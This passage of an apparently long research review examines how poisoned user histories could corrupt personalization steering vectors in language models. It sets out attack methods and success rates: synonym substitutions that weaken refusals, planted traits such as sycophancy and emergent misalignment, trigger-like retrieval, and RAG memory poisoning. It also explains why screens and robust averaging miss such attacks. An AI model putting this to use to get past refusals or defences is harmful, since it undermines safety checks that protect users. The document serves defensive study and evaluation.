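Recomputing the vector confirms only that it is the mean difference of the supplied texts. The texts carry the attack, so a correct calculation reproduces the poisoned vector. Even this check is stricter than current practice. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and distribution formats, including llama.cpp's control vectors, and found that they lacked digital signatures and any check that a file is unaltered. A personalization service computes its vectors itself, so it wouldn't need a certificate, but it would still compute a bad vector from a corrupted history.

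A test on harmless prompts misses the poisoning for a different reason. In the threshold picture from earlier, harmless requests already score too low for the model to refuse them, so lowering their scores further has no visible effect. Lower scores matter only for requests that the model would otherwise refuse, and a user testing a Spanish vector has no reason to try those.

In the calculations for coordinated corruption, the vector could also turn a long way and keep most of its original effect. Anderson and colleagues saw similar tolerance when they added artificial points directly to the activation data to turn vectors by set angles. Steering weakened as the angle grew, with a lot of variation between runs, and they concluded that steering works within a cone of directions.

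Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Most of the substitutions were near-synonyms, and a language model that screened the poisoned texts flagged only about 2 percent.

A test on harmful prompts would have exposed these vectors. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) applies such tests to vectors that developers add during fine-tuning, and measures attack success alongside coherence and general knowledge. A service with personalization vectors would have to test each user's vector separately and retest it after every update.

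### How a personal history differs from a shared dataset

StyleVector also averages differences between activations, so the same geometry applies. But the attack relied on several conditions that a user's history only partly meets.

**White-box access.** The program that chose the substitutions needed the model's weights. A malicious user of a hosted open-weight model could run such a program at home, and each attack in the study took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU. An outsider who doesn't know which model the assistant uses couldn't tune text to it, and text tuned to a different model might not work. Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test that, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that prompt endings optimized to imitate a steering vector in one model transfer poorly to others. An attacker without the weights could still write entries that openly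 comply with harmful requests, but a content filter could easily catch those.

**Control of both texts.** In the experiment, the attacker could edit both texts in every pair, but a StyleVector attacker can't write the neutral response. This halves the maximum effect of small edits. Let B be the furthest that the permitted edits can move the activation of one text. Editing both texts can then move each side's average by at most B, and the difference between the two averages by at most 2B. Editing only the user's responses can move the difference by at most B, and editing only a share e of them can move it by at most e · B.

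The next table applies this scaling to Llama's lower-case vector. The first value is measured. The others are rough calculations that assume both sides contributed equally to the turn and that the rest of the vector stays the same.

| Texts the attacker can edit | Cosine with the anti-refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Both texts in every pair | 0.48 |
| The response in every entry | 0.26 |
| The response in half the entries | 0.14 |
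| The response in a tenth of the entries | 0.03 |

When Aidakhmetov and colleagues restricted the attack so that this vector's cosine reached only 0.21, attack success was 8 percent, compared with 4 percent for the clean vector. Swapping a few words in part of a history would therefore probably achieve very little. However, someone who writes whole entries can change much more than a few words. Nobody appears to have measured how far such an entry could push against refusal while still reading like the user's own writing.

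The attacker usually can't see the neutral response, but may not need to. Its activation, nᵢ, doesn't depend on the planted response, so any change to pᵢ changes the difference pᵢ − nᵢ by the same amount. The attacker also doesn't need to know the user's other entries, because each entry contributes separately to a mean.

The neutral response could sometimes help the attacker by refusing an input that the user's response answers. The input needn't be harmful. *PatchBench* (2026) includes a steering method that computes a refusal vector from harmless prompts, each with one refusing and one complying ending. Such pairs could also arise without an attacker, for example if a nurse's history includes questions about drug doses that an overcautious neutral model declines to answer. Dropping every pair whose neutral response is a refusal would avoid this particular problem.

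The attacker chose the package's recommended steering strength to get the most harmful answers while the package still looked normal. StyleVector's developers choose the strength for writing quality, so the published success rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect if someone else set it.

**When steering begins.** In the main tests, the researchers added the vector only while the model read the request, whereas StyleVector steers only the tokens that come after the prompt. If that description is exact, the model picks the first token of its answer from an unsteered activation, so a refusal could begin as usual. This timing could offer some protection if the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses.

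Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tried steering both the request and the answer, at lower strengths. Attacks on Gemma succeeded 43 percent of the time with the poisoned Spanish vector and 2 percent with the clean one. For Llama's lower-case vector, the rates were 40 percent when poisoned and 6 percent when clean. They didn't test steering the answer alone, so the results don't show whether StyleVector's timing would help.

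The experiment also read activations at the end of a request, while StyleVector reads them at the end of a response, where the substitutions may have less effect.

Genuine entries, which the attacker didn't write, dilute the planted ones, as the table shows. This protects a victim whose account someone else has tampered with, but it doesn't protect the provider when users poison their own histories, because those users may control every response. The number of texts isn't an obstacle either, because 20 pairs is about the size of the average history in the tweet-writing benchmark. Retrieval weakens the dilution in GLASS, as it does in FleetPilot, because Chen and colleagues designed GLASS to draw some of its vectors from a stored bank to suit each request.

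An attack that depends on particular synonyms works only if the system stores them unchanged. The personalization benchmarks use the user's text as written, but a system that computed its vectors from rewritten memories would lose much of the attacker's wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that such rewriting may be why Mem0 stored hostile text less often than the other memory systems they tested.

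Some designs give an attacker no text to edit. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) personalizes how much toxic language a model uses by asking people to choose between completions. The system computes a shared direction from everyone's choices and adjusts it with a few numbers for each user. An attacker could choose dishonestly but couldn't hide anything in the text.

Together, these differences make the published attack much harder for an outsider to reproduce. They are less of an obstacle to a malicious user who runs the same open model locally and controls the whole history.

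### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants entries in a user's history, computes a personalization vector from them and then measures refusals. Two related studies don't involve user history. Aidakhmetov and colleagues start from a dataset that the attacker publishes, and Yan and colleagues, who cite that work, study malicious steering plug-ins that victims download.

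The closest complete test works through text in the prompt. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious user who can influence an assistant's memory only by chatting with it. The user first mentions harmless-looking background, such as a fictional project or role, and later makes a harmful request that fits it. The assistant retrieves the background from memory, and the model takes it as a sign that the request has an innocent purpose. Attack success averaged around 20 percent across the memory systems tested, compared with 3.1 percent without memory.

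In that experiment, harmless-looking text in a history weakened refusals, and the attacker needed no access to the model's weights. However, the attack depends on what the memory means. A fictional project makes a request seem legitimate because the model can read about the project and connect the request to it. Averaging activations into a steering vector would lose most of that detail, and the vector would also have to affect requests unrelated to the project.

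Guo and colleagues measured the shift in activations while the model was reading the memories, so their result doesn't fill this gap. A vector computed from the same memories might not cause the same shift.

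## Can a poisoned history implant a behaviour?

An attacker might poison a user's history for reasons other than weakening refusals, such as to produce a general trait like flattery, harmful behaviour across many subjects, or a change only when the user asks about a chosen topic. Researchers have used steering vectors to produce the first two, but nobody appears to have done so by planting entries in a user's history. A change limited to one topic would probably require a system that selects its vectors for each query.

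### Traits that a single direction can carry

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait, and again under an instruction to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists monitoring as a use, since a developer can check how strongly a model's activations point along the vector.

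StyleVector computes the same kind of difference, but the text that shows the trait comes from the user's history. If a user's stored responses were full of flattery and the neutral responses weren't, the personalization vector would probably resemble a persona vector for flattery. The two methods performed almost equally well when Du and colleagues used them to imitate users' headlines, with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.171 for the best persona-vector variant and 0.169 for StyleVector.

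Some traits respond to steering much more than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 and had gpt-oss-20b rate from 0 to 100 how clearly the answers showed each trait. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it.

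| Group of traits | Traits tested | Steerable in Qwen3-8B | Steerable in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| Clinicians' manner with patients | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both models already showed most of the other traits without steering, such as patience and goal-orientation, so a vector could add little. Hyperbole increased the most in both models. Qwen also became impolite and prone to making things up, while gpt-oss became sycophantic. An advertiser might well want some of these traits.

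A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable. Neither model showed them by default, but steering could bring out nearly all of them, including premature reassurance and excessive intimacy. A vector that induces such a trait could harm someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support.

Openly harmful traits were harder to induce. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, strongly resisted steering even at high strengths. When Zeng and colleagues tried to compute a vector for "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples. They therefore took the vector from a less safe fine-tuned version and added it to the original model, whose average score for evil answers rose as high as 62. The model still refused in some cases because it detected, partway through its written reasoning, that it was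 heading toward harmful content.

The model's refusal to write examples wouldn't protect StyleVector, because an attacker could plant examples that the model would never write. Nobody appears to have tested whether a vector computed from those examples would have the same effect as the one from the fine-tuned model.

A planted trait would also have to coexist with the user's own style. Anderson and colleagues showed that coordinated corruption of a minority of contrast pairs can add a second behaviour to a vector, but combined behaviours can interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen toward two general traits at once, testing all 171 possible pairs. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened sharply in 40. They applied both vectors at full strength, whereas a poisoned average would contain less of each.

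Planting one trait could also change others that the attacker didn't choose. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, depended on one another.

### When the user really wants sharper language

A change that bears on safety is not always an attack, because people disagree about how much hostile or profane language is acceptable, and a personalized model may have to follow their preferences. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward the level of toxicity that people preferred, using preferences from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers.

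Diaconescu first computed a single vector for all users from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of each steered answer and of the answer the person had preferred. The error was the gap between the two scores, so an answer could err by being too mild or too toxic. At a steering strength of 0.3, the error fell by 32 percent for borderline harmful prompts and by 52 percent for safe but sensitive ones. It changed by less than 5 percent for the two less contested groups of prompts. Each group had only 25 prompts, and the overall improvement was statistically significant only at a strength of 0.6, where it was 24 percent.

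In one example, the prompt was an argument that assisted suicide should be illegal. The person preferred an answer more toxic than the model's own, but steering made the model's answer milder, and so further from what the person wanted. To serve this person well, the system would have to allow sharper language on a contested subject. A history with this preference in it could look much like one that an attacker had filled with hostile text.

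The thesis also personalizes the vector by combining four directions, for toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats, with weights that depend on each user's ratings. Diaconescu tried two ways to set the weights. In one, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so dishonest ratings could change the balance between the directions but couldn't reverse any of them. The other learns the weights from people's choices and allows negative values, so an attacker could reverse a direction with a consistent set of choices.

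Diaconescu warns that reversing the sign could amplify toxicity and that users might use personalization to get around safeguards, but didn't test either danger. The evidence that individual users benefited is weak. Steering favoured the user's preferred answer over the rejected one in 60 percent of cases with the first set of weights and 55 percent with the second, compared with 54 percent for the shared vector. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

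### Harmful answers across unrelated subjects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could carry it into a model that had never had the fine-tuning. Their main experiment used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and had three steps:

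1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 6,000 programming requests with insecure code as the answers.
2. They gave the same requests, without the answers, to the original and the copy. They subtracted the original's activations from the copy's and averaged the differences.
3. They added the resulting vectors to the original at four middle layers, at a strength of 3, while it read a new request and began its answer.

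They then sent the models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 300 from HEx-PHI. An answer counted only if it was both harmful and coherent. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that produced such an answer from each of the six models.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
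| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

On HEx-PHI, the steered models gave harmful answers to between 15 and 62 percent of requests, compared with less than 5 percent for the original models. The steered 27-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of the two benchmarks, from malware to financial advice. Vectors from copies fine-tuned on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice also made this model less safe.

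Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code as a control. The resulting vector produced no harmful answers to any of the 613 requests, and nearly all the answers were coherent. This suggests that the subject of the fine-tuning matters. However, they didn't adjust the two vectors to the same length, so a shorter control vector could explain part of the difference.

In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but the vectors from those fine-tuned models increased them. At a strength of 3, the researchers added three times the measured difference at each chosen layer, which may disrupt a model in ways that fine-tuning doesn't.

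The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the steering strength. In a separate test that steered the first 16 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, the rate was 0.3 percent at a strength of 1, 37 percent at 2.5, and zero at 5, where almost all the output was incoherent. The exact rates are uncertain, because a comparison of layers lists 33.5 percent for what appear to be the same settings that gave 23.3 percent in the main test.

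Both benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, so these results mainly show that refusals fail across many subjects. Betley and colleagues described a broader effect, in which their models gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions and could do so while still refusing direct requests for harm. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan that comes closer to this effect. In that study, vectors optimized to produce vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to open-ended questions.

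None of these vectors came from a user's text. Cao and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned on thousands of examples, giving both the same requests. StyleVector instead compares one model's activations for two different texts. If someone filled a user's history with bad medical advice, the resulting vector might capture the difference between bad and good advice, but nobody appears to have shown that its effects would spread to other subjects.

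Afonin and colleagues reported in 2026 that examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour in a prompt can be enough to produce broad misalignment. FleetPilot's vectors measure how activations change when entries from a user's history are in the prompt, so they might capture some of this effect. This is a guess that would need its own experiment.

### A fixed vector has no trigger of its own

StyleVector computes its vector before the query arrives, so it adds the same vector whether the question is about laptops or cooking.

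The vector's effects can still vary between queries, because later layers combine it with activations that depend on the query. The shared vector in the Delft thesis changed answers on sensitive subjects much more than answers on uncontroversial ones. But these differences depend on how the model works, and an attacker who can only write text has little control over them.

FleetPilot gives the query a larger role, because it averages only the vectors of the K entries that match best. When a planted entry is among them, it displaces another entry and changes the average by

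(Δ_planted − Δ_displaced) / K

where Δ is an entry's stored vector. The subject of the planted entry could therefore act as a trigger.

The trigger would be less precise in a short history, because the system always retrieves K entries, even if none of them is a good match. In a history of n entries, each entry is retrieved for an average of K/n of queries. If K were 5, this would be about 4 percent in Du and colleagues' abstract-writing data, where users had 118 entries on average, and about 41 percent in their smallest dataset, which had 12 entries per user. In a history that short, a planted entry would affect many unrelated answers, which would make the attack easier to notice.

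Other steering methods also depend on the query, though they don't use a personal history. *IDEEA* (2026) groups examples into clusters and can use the steering direction of the cluster nearest the current activation. *FineSteer* (2026) uses a gate that turns steering on only for certain kinds of query. If a service built its clusters or gate from users' data, an attacker could gain similar control over when steering happens.

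### Evidence from poisoned databases

The best evidence on entries that act only for chosen queries comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up texts in a database and puts them in the prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the database. The attacker can't read the rest of the database or query the model. For a planted text to work, the system must retrieve it for the chosen question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. With five planted texts per question in a database of 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time on one standard set of questions.

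An attacker can also tie the effect to a phrase instead of a question. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records that an agent retrieves when the user's request contains a chosen trigger, and tested them on agents for driving, question answering and health records. The planted records made up less than 0.1 percent of the stored data, but the agents retrieved them in 82 percent of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63 percent. Without the trigger, the agents' performance fell by less than 1 percent. However, the attacker must be able to get the trigger into the request, and in the main design can also inspect the system's retrieval encoder.

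Later tests are harder for the attacker. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the five texts in PoisonedRAG could fill all five places in the prompt, leaving no genuine text for comparison. Korn planted a single text and tested four system designs with GPT-5-mini. The attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date. It succeeded 82 percent of the time in an ordinary system that retrieves ten texts, and 24 percent of the time in a design where the model works through all the material on a topic piece by piece.

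The result also depends on which attack is used against which model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-text attacks on eight models. Against GPT-5.5, a one-text version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 30 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the question set, and CorruptRAG 69 to 91 percent. A third attack reached 91 to 99 percent against GPT-5.2, while none of the five exceeded 67 percent against the older GPT-4o.

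These rates may be somewhat too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every response that contained the false answer, which would include any that mentioned it only to reject it. But newer models are clearly still vulnerable. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that stronger reasoning made models more vulnerable to an attack that relies on the model to draw the false conclusion itself. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

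### From retrieved text to retrieved vectors

These attacks all work through text that the model reads. Nobody appears to have tested them on a system that retrieves steering vectors, so extending their results to FleetPilot is an inference. That inference is stronger for one of PoisonedRAG's two conditions than for the other.

The first condition, retrieval, probably carries over. FleetPilot uses the same encoder, Contriever, and the same kind of score as Korn and Zhurekbay and colleagues. A planted entry in a user's history also competes with dozens of other entries instead of millions. However, the planted text is only part of the encoder's input for each entry, so the match may be less exact.

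The second condition is much less likely to carry over. In RAG, the model uses the planted text as evidence about the question, but in FleetPilot, a planted response largely cancels out of its own entry's vector. An attacker might therefore have more control over when a vector acts than over what it does.

An attacker would probably find it easier to change the answers to particular questions through the retrieved text in FleetPilot's prompt than through its vectors.

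### What a vector is unlikely to carry

A personalization vector is a poor way to plant a specific fact, and an experiment by Cao and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of this. They rated how much unnecessary programming content the harmful answers contained, from 0 to 100. On StrongREJECT, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 40 after fine-tuning on insecure code, while the original model steered with the vector from that fine-tuning averaged 11. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40 and 2. The vectors led the models to give harmful answers but carried over much less of the subject matter.

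A steering vector might make a model bring up a topic more often. According to Cao and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2026) took activation differences from narrowly fine-tuned models, added them back into the activations, and got text related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

Instructions with several steps face another obstacle, because a vector that is the same at every token can't indicate which step comes next. This may also be why Subbiah and colleagues' vectors failed on rhyme and screenplay format. An attacker might still trigger a procedure the model already knows, such as a habit of ending answers with a recommendation.

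These limits come partly from averaging. A single vector can have quite specific effects when someone optimizes it directly, as Hewitt's four-task vector shows, but a person who plants text in a history can't choose the vector's numbers that way. Nobody appears to have measured how specific a planted behaviour can be before averaging removes it.

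## Which defences work on the history?

Before a service computes a vector from a user's history, it can screen the texts, check where they came from, choose an average that discounts outliers, or cap what each entry contributes. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences on a personalization vector. The evidence comes from shared steering datasets and from assistants that store memories as text.

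### Screening the texts

The simplest defence is to read the entries and reject suspicious ones. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, which showed that swapping a few words can make vectors work against refusal, also tested this defence. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that looked harmful, resembled a jailbreak or showed signs of tampering. It flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts, or 1.8 percent. It also flagged all 128 harmful requests included as a check, and none of the 448 harmless or unedited texts.

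Most of those flags were accidents. Eleven came from versions of one request to explain something to a ten-year-old, in which a swapped noun suggested a danger to children. Three more came from a request about food in which the swap replaced the food with a person. An attacker could run the same screen, drop the flagged texts and continue the attack.

Screening fails here because a text's meaning is a poor guide to how it changes the steering vector. Two synonyms can shift the activations differently, and the model's weights determine which one shifts them away from refusal, so a reader can't tell from the words. Because the small shifts add up across the dataset, no single text has to stand out.

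A strict screen would also reject some entries that do little to the steering vector. A crime novelist's history is full of violence, but if the neutral responses describe the same murders, subtracting them cancels much of the subject matter. Screening is more useful against crude attacks, such as entries that openly comply with harmful requests.

Screening for text memories has a similar weakness. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded false statements in the memory system that his company develops. The system's four-stage screen caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. These memories made up 1.2 percent of the stored text and cut the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85 to 30 percent. A screen that could look up the facts might catch some of them, but it wouldn't help against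 poisoned style entries, which needn't contain anything false.

### Checking where an entry came from

A service can also label each entry with its source and trust the user's own messages more than web pages or emails. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this defence on text memories, using six current models as assistants in a simulated back office. The test gave each model 150 planted items, such as a false payout account in a supplier's email.

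With no defence, 2 to 93 percent of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Labelling untrusted memories as such reduced this to 0 or 1 percent for four models, but the rate was still 15 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. In another version, the software blocked actions based on untrusted memories until the user approved them. Planted items then succeeded only when the simulated user approved a bad request by mistake. When the user approved half of the bad requests, 15 percent of the attacks on Llama succeeded.

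Even when nobody was attacking, the enforced rule lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89 and 100 percent to 86 percent. Each genuine fact from an outside document required one exchange with the user before the assistant could act on it.

Personalized steering would need a different version of this rule. Motwani's software intervenes when an untrusted memory is about to trigger a payment or a message. A steering vector affects every answer, so there is no comparable point at which to intervene. The model also can't read a label on an individual entry once it has been averaged with others. The service therefore has to decide whether to include each entry before it computes the vector.

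Labels would also make repair easier. When Motwani deleted everything that came from the malicious documents, no planted items remained in the labelled memories, but 67 to 93 percent of the saved ones remained in the unlabelled memories. A steering service could do the same if it stored each entry's difference, dᵢ = pᵢ − nᵢ. Removing entry j from an average of n entries gives

s′ = (n · s − dⱼ) / (n − 1)

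The service wouldn't have to run the model again.

This works only if the records keep their source labels. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an assistant loses these labels when it summarizes its records. The summary can keep the attacker's request but drop the malicious wording and the record of who wrote it. A service that computed vectors from summaries would have to preserve each source label through every rewrite.

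A service could give untrusted entries less weight instead of excluding them. The right weight is hard to set in systems that retrieve text. In Karunanidhi's system, the default penalty for untrusted sources made no measurable difference. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 percent when most of the untrusted text was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the same penalty pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4 percent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with trust thresholds, which could block every entry or let subtle attacks through.

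Lowering the weight of untrusted entries changes an average more gradually than a ranking. Suppose planted entries make up 30 percent of a history, and the service correctly marks them as untrusted and gives them a quarter of the normal weight. Their share of the total weight falls to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.7), or about 10 percent. Genuine entries from untrusted sources would still contribute something.

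### Telling a change of mind from an attack

Source labels fail when users pass on hostile text themselves, because that text is labelled "user" like everything else they send. Suppose an assistant has learned that someone likes detailed technical answers, and a message now asks for short summaries without code. The user may have changed jobs, want brevity only in meetings, or be joking. They may also have pasted a passage from a document without noticing a sentence that an attacker put there.

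Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on how well simple rules can separate these cases. They consider any rule that sees only two things: how long ago something last confirmed the old preference, and which channel the new one came through. Such a rule can make two kinds of error. It can accept an injected update or reject a genuine one. The two error rates satisfy

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − TV

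TV is the total variation distance between genuine and injected updates, as seen through those two features. If G(x) and A(x) are the shares of genuine and injected updates with features x, then

TV = ½ · Σ |G(x) − A(x)|

It is 0 when the two kinds of update look identical and 1 when they never overlap.

If a rule accepts a share g of genuine updates and a share a of injected ones, its error rates add up to a + (1 − g), which is 1 − (g − a). The gap g − a can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of cases. The error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − TV. An attacker who imitates the timing and channel of genuine updates perfectly brings TV down to 0, so the error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

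Hossain and colleagues checked the formula on 480 pairs of genuine and injected updates, matched by topic and position in the conversation. The estimated distance was 0.3354, so a filter's false acceptance and false rejection rates had to total at least 0.6646. A provenance filter, which accepts updates from the user's channel and rejects the rest, had rates of 0.2083 and 0.4563, which add up to 0.6646. The researchers treat this as a test of their software, since the inequality has to hold on any sample.

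The limit doesn't apply to rules that read more of the history. A separate classifier that did so was right about 83.5 percent of the matched cases, which corresponds to error rates that total 0.33. CAPTURE tries to use this extra information. A small language model extracts any stated preference from each new message or document, along with its scope and how long it is likely to last. A second component, the gate, compares this with a running estimate of what the user wants and chooses one of six actions:

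- keep the old preference;
- add the new one;
- limit a preference to one context;
- replace the old preference;
- quarantine the new one;
- ask the user.

A quarantined preference stays in storage but can't affect any answer. If nothing confirms it within about 14 days, the system drops it. Quarantined entries can't confirm one another, so planting several at once doesn't help an attacker if the gate quarantines them all. Of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, 58 percent ended this way.

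The gate triggers a question to the user when its probabilities are spread too evenly over the six actions. Asking gets around the limit because the answer adds new information. In the theory, asking is better when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is below the error rate of the best rule that doesn't use questions. CAPTURE used questions in 7.8 percent of interactions, and the simulated users answered correctly 92 percent of the time. Without questions, poisoning succeeded 5 percentage points more often.

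The main test used 480 simulated conversations with 96 artificial users. The table gives percentages. An attack counts as successful if the assistant's answer follows the injected preference.

| Method | Standard attacks | Attacks by outside testers | Attacks adapted to the defence | Genuine updates followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that favours recent entries | 51.6 | 50.4 | not tested | 85.7 |
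| Provenance filter | 20.0 | 26.3 | 22.1 | 74.1 |
| Simpler network, same training labels | 15.9 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 82.1 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 83.5 |

Against standard attacks, CAPTURE was safer and more responsive than the provenance filter. Much of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples of genuine and injected updates, since a simpler network trained on the same labels performed almost as well.

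Which defence works better depends on how the hostile text arrives. When instructions were hidden in outside documents, 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded against the provenance filter and 7.0 percent against CAPTURE. When users had unknowingly pasted in the hostile text, 43.6 percent succeeded against the filter and 17.5 percent against CAPTURE.

In the adapted attacks, the attacker had CAPTURE's released weights and searched for wordings that the gate would accept. These attacks succeeded 24.7 percent of the time, more than twice the standard rate, and 38.1 percent of the time with pasted text. The provenance filter's rate of 22.1 percent is slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. CAPTURE therefore offers no clear gain in security against such an attacker, and an operator who expects one would choose it for its responsiveness to genuine changes.

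Hossain and colleagues also collected real conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks and inserted attacks afterwards. Of those attacks, 12 percent succeeded against CAPTURE and 15 percent against the provenance filter, with wide margins of error.

CAPTURE protects only stated preferences, so it would miss some attacks on steering. About seven in ten messages and documents in its data contained no preference, and its extractor is trained to skip them. A headline with a few carefully chosen synonyms states no preference either, so CAPTURE would ignore it, but StyleVector would average it into the steering vector. A steering service could still use CAPTURE's quarantine to keep new entries out of the average until later ones resemble them. Patient attackers would remain a problem, because about a fifth of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeated a small shift over many turns, which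 looks much like a gradual change of taste.

None of this stops users who poison their own histories, because they wrote the entries themselves and can answer any question as they like. The theory assumes that attackers can't impersonate the user or control the answers, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over the user's account either.

### Averaging that discounts outliers

If a bad entry gets past these checks, the service can still compute the average in a way that gives that entry less influence. A single extreme value can move an ordinary mean any distance. Anderson and colleagues tried several of the many robust alternatives from statistics in their experiments on corrupted steering data.

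The one that worked best comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, describe a practical version:

1. Take half of the points, split them into ten groups and average each group. For each coordinate, the median of the ten averages gives a rough centre, μ′. A few bad groups can't move a median far.
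2. Measure how far every point lies from μ′ and set aside the farthest ones. The operator decides how many, based on the largest share of corruption they expect.
3. Correct the rough centre with the points that are left from the other half:

estimate = μ′ + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − μ′)

Here n is the total number of points.

In the steering experiments, Anderson and colleagues applied this estimator separately to the activations with and without the behaviour, then subtracted one result from the other. On clean data, the estimator changed almost nothing. When up to 30 percent of the data was random text, steering worked as well as with a vector computed from the clean pairs alone. When answers were swapped instead, steering came close to that level until corruption reached 40 percent, mostly because the estimator restored the vector's length. When the injected behaviour was roughly opposite to the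 intended one, the estimator removed most of the effect on both behaviours.

The robust estimator was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. In one test, the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into wealth-seeking data, and the robust vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary average was. The estimator identifies outliers only by their distance from the centre, and here it apparently treated genuine activations as outliers and kept the injected ones. It still usually weakened the injected behaviour when the two were similar.

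An attack on refusal would probably fall between these cases, because style vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular to the anti-refusal direction. For unrelated behaviours, Anderson and colleagues found that the estimator partly corrected the vector.

The other estimators tested mostly gave the same result as the ordinary mean. One reason is that almost every genuine point in high-dimensional data lies far from the mean. If each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical point is about √4096, or 64, from the mean. An attacker can place a tight cluster of points at the same distance, and no filter based on that distance will detect them. If the cluster makes up 10 percent of the data, it moves the mean by about 6.4.

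Quantum entropy scoring, a more elaborate method, looks for directions in which the data vary more than expected. A tight cluster should show up this way, and the method did best in Anderson and Phillips' tests on artificial bell-curve data. On steering data it often found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because real activations don't follow a bell curve, and that having more dimensions than data points adds to the problem. With few points, even clean data vary a lot in some directions by chance. Anderson and Phillips therefore add an allowance that grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of data points. A larger allowance makes a planted cluster harder to detect, and for 4,096 dimensions this term is about 2.3 with 800 entries, 6.4 with 100 and 20 with ten.

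Personal histories may be too short for the Lee–Valiant method as well. The average history in the tweet-writing benchmark has 18 entries, so half of it, nine entries, can't fill the ten groups in the first step. A service could use fewer groups, but the rough centre would then be easier to move.

Every method of this kind also requires most entries in the history to be clean. When users poison their own histories, most entries may be poisoned, and the method then cannot recover a clean average.

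### Capping each entry's contribution

Clipping makes no attempt to find the bad entries. It limits how much any entry can do. If an entry's difference dᵢ is longer than some limit C, the service shortens it to C and keeps its direction:

clipped dᵢ = dᵢ · min(1, C / ‖dᵢ‖)

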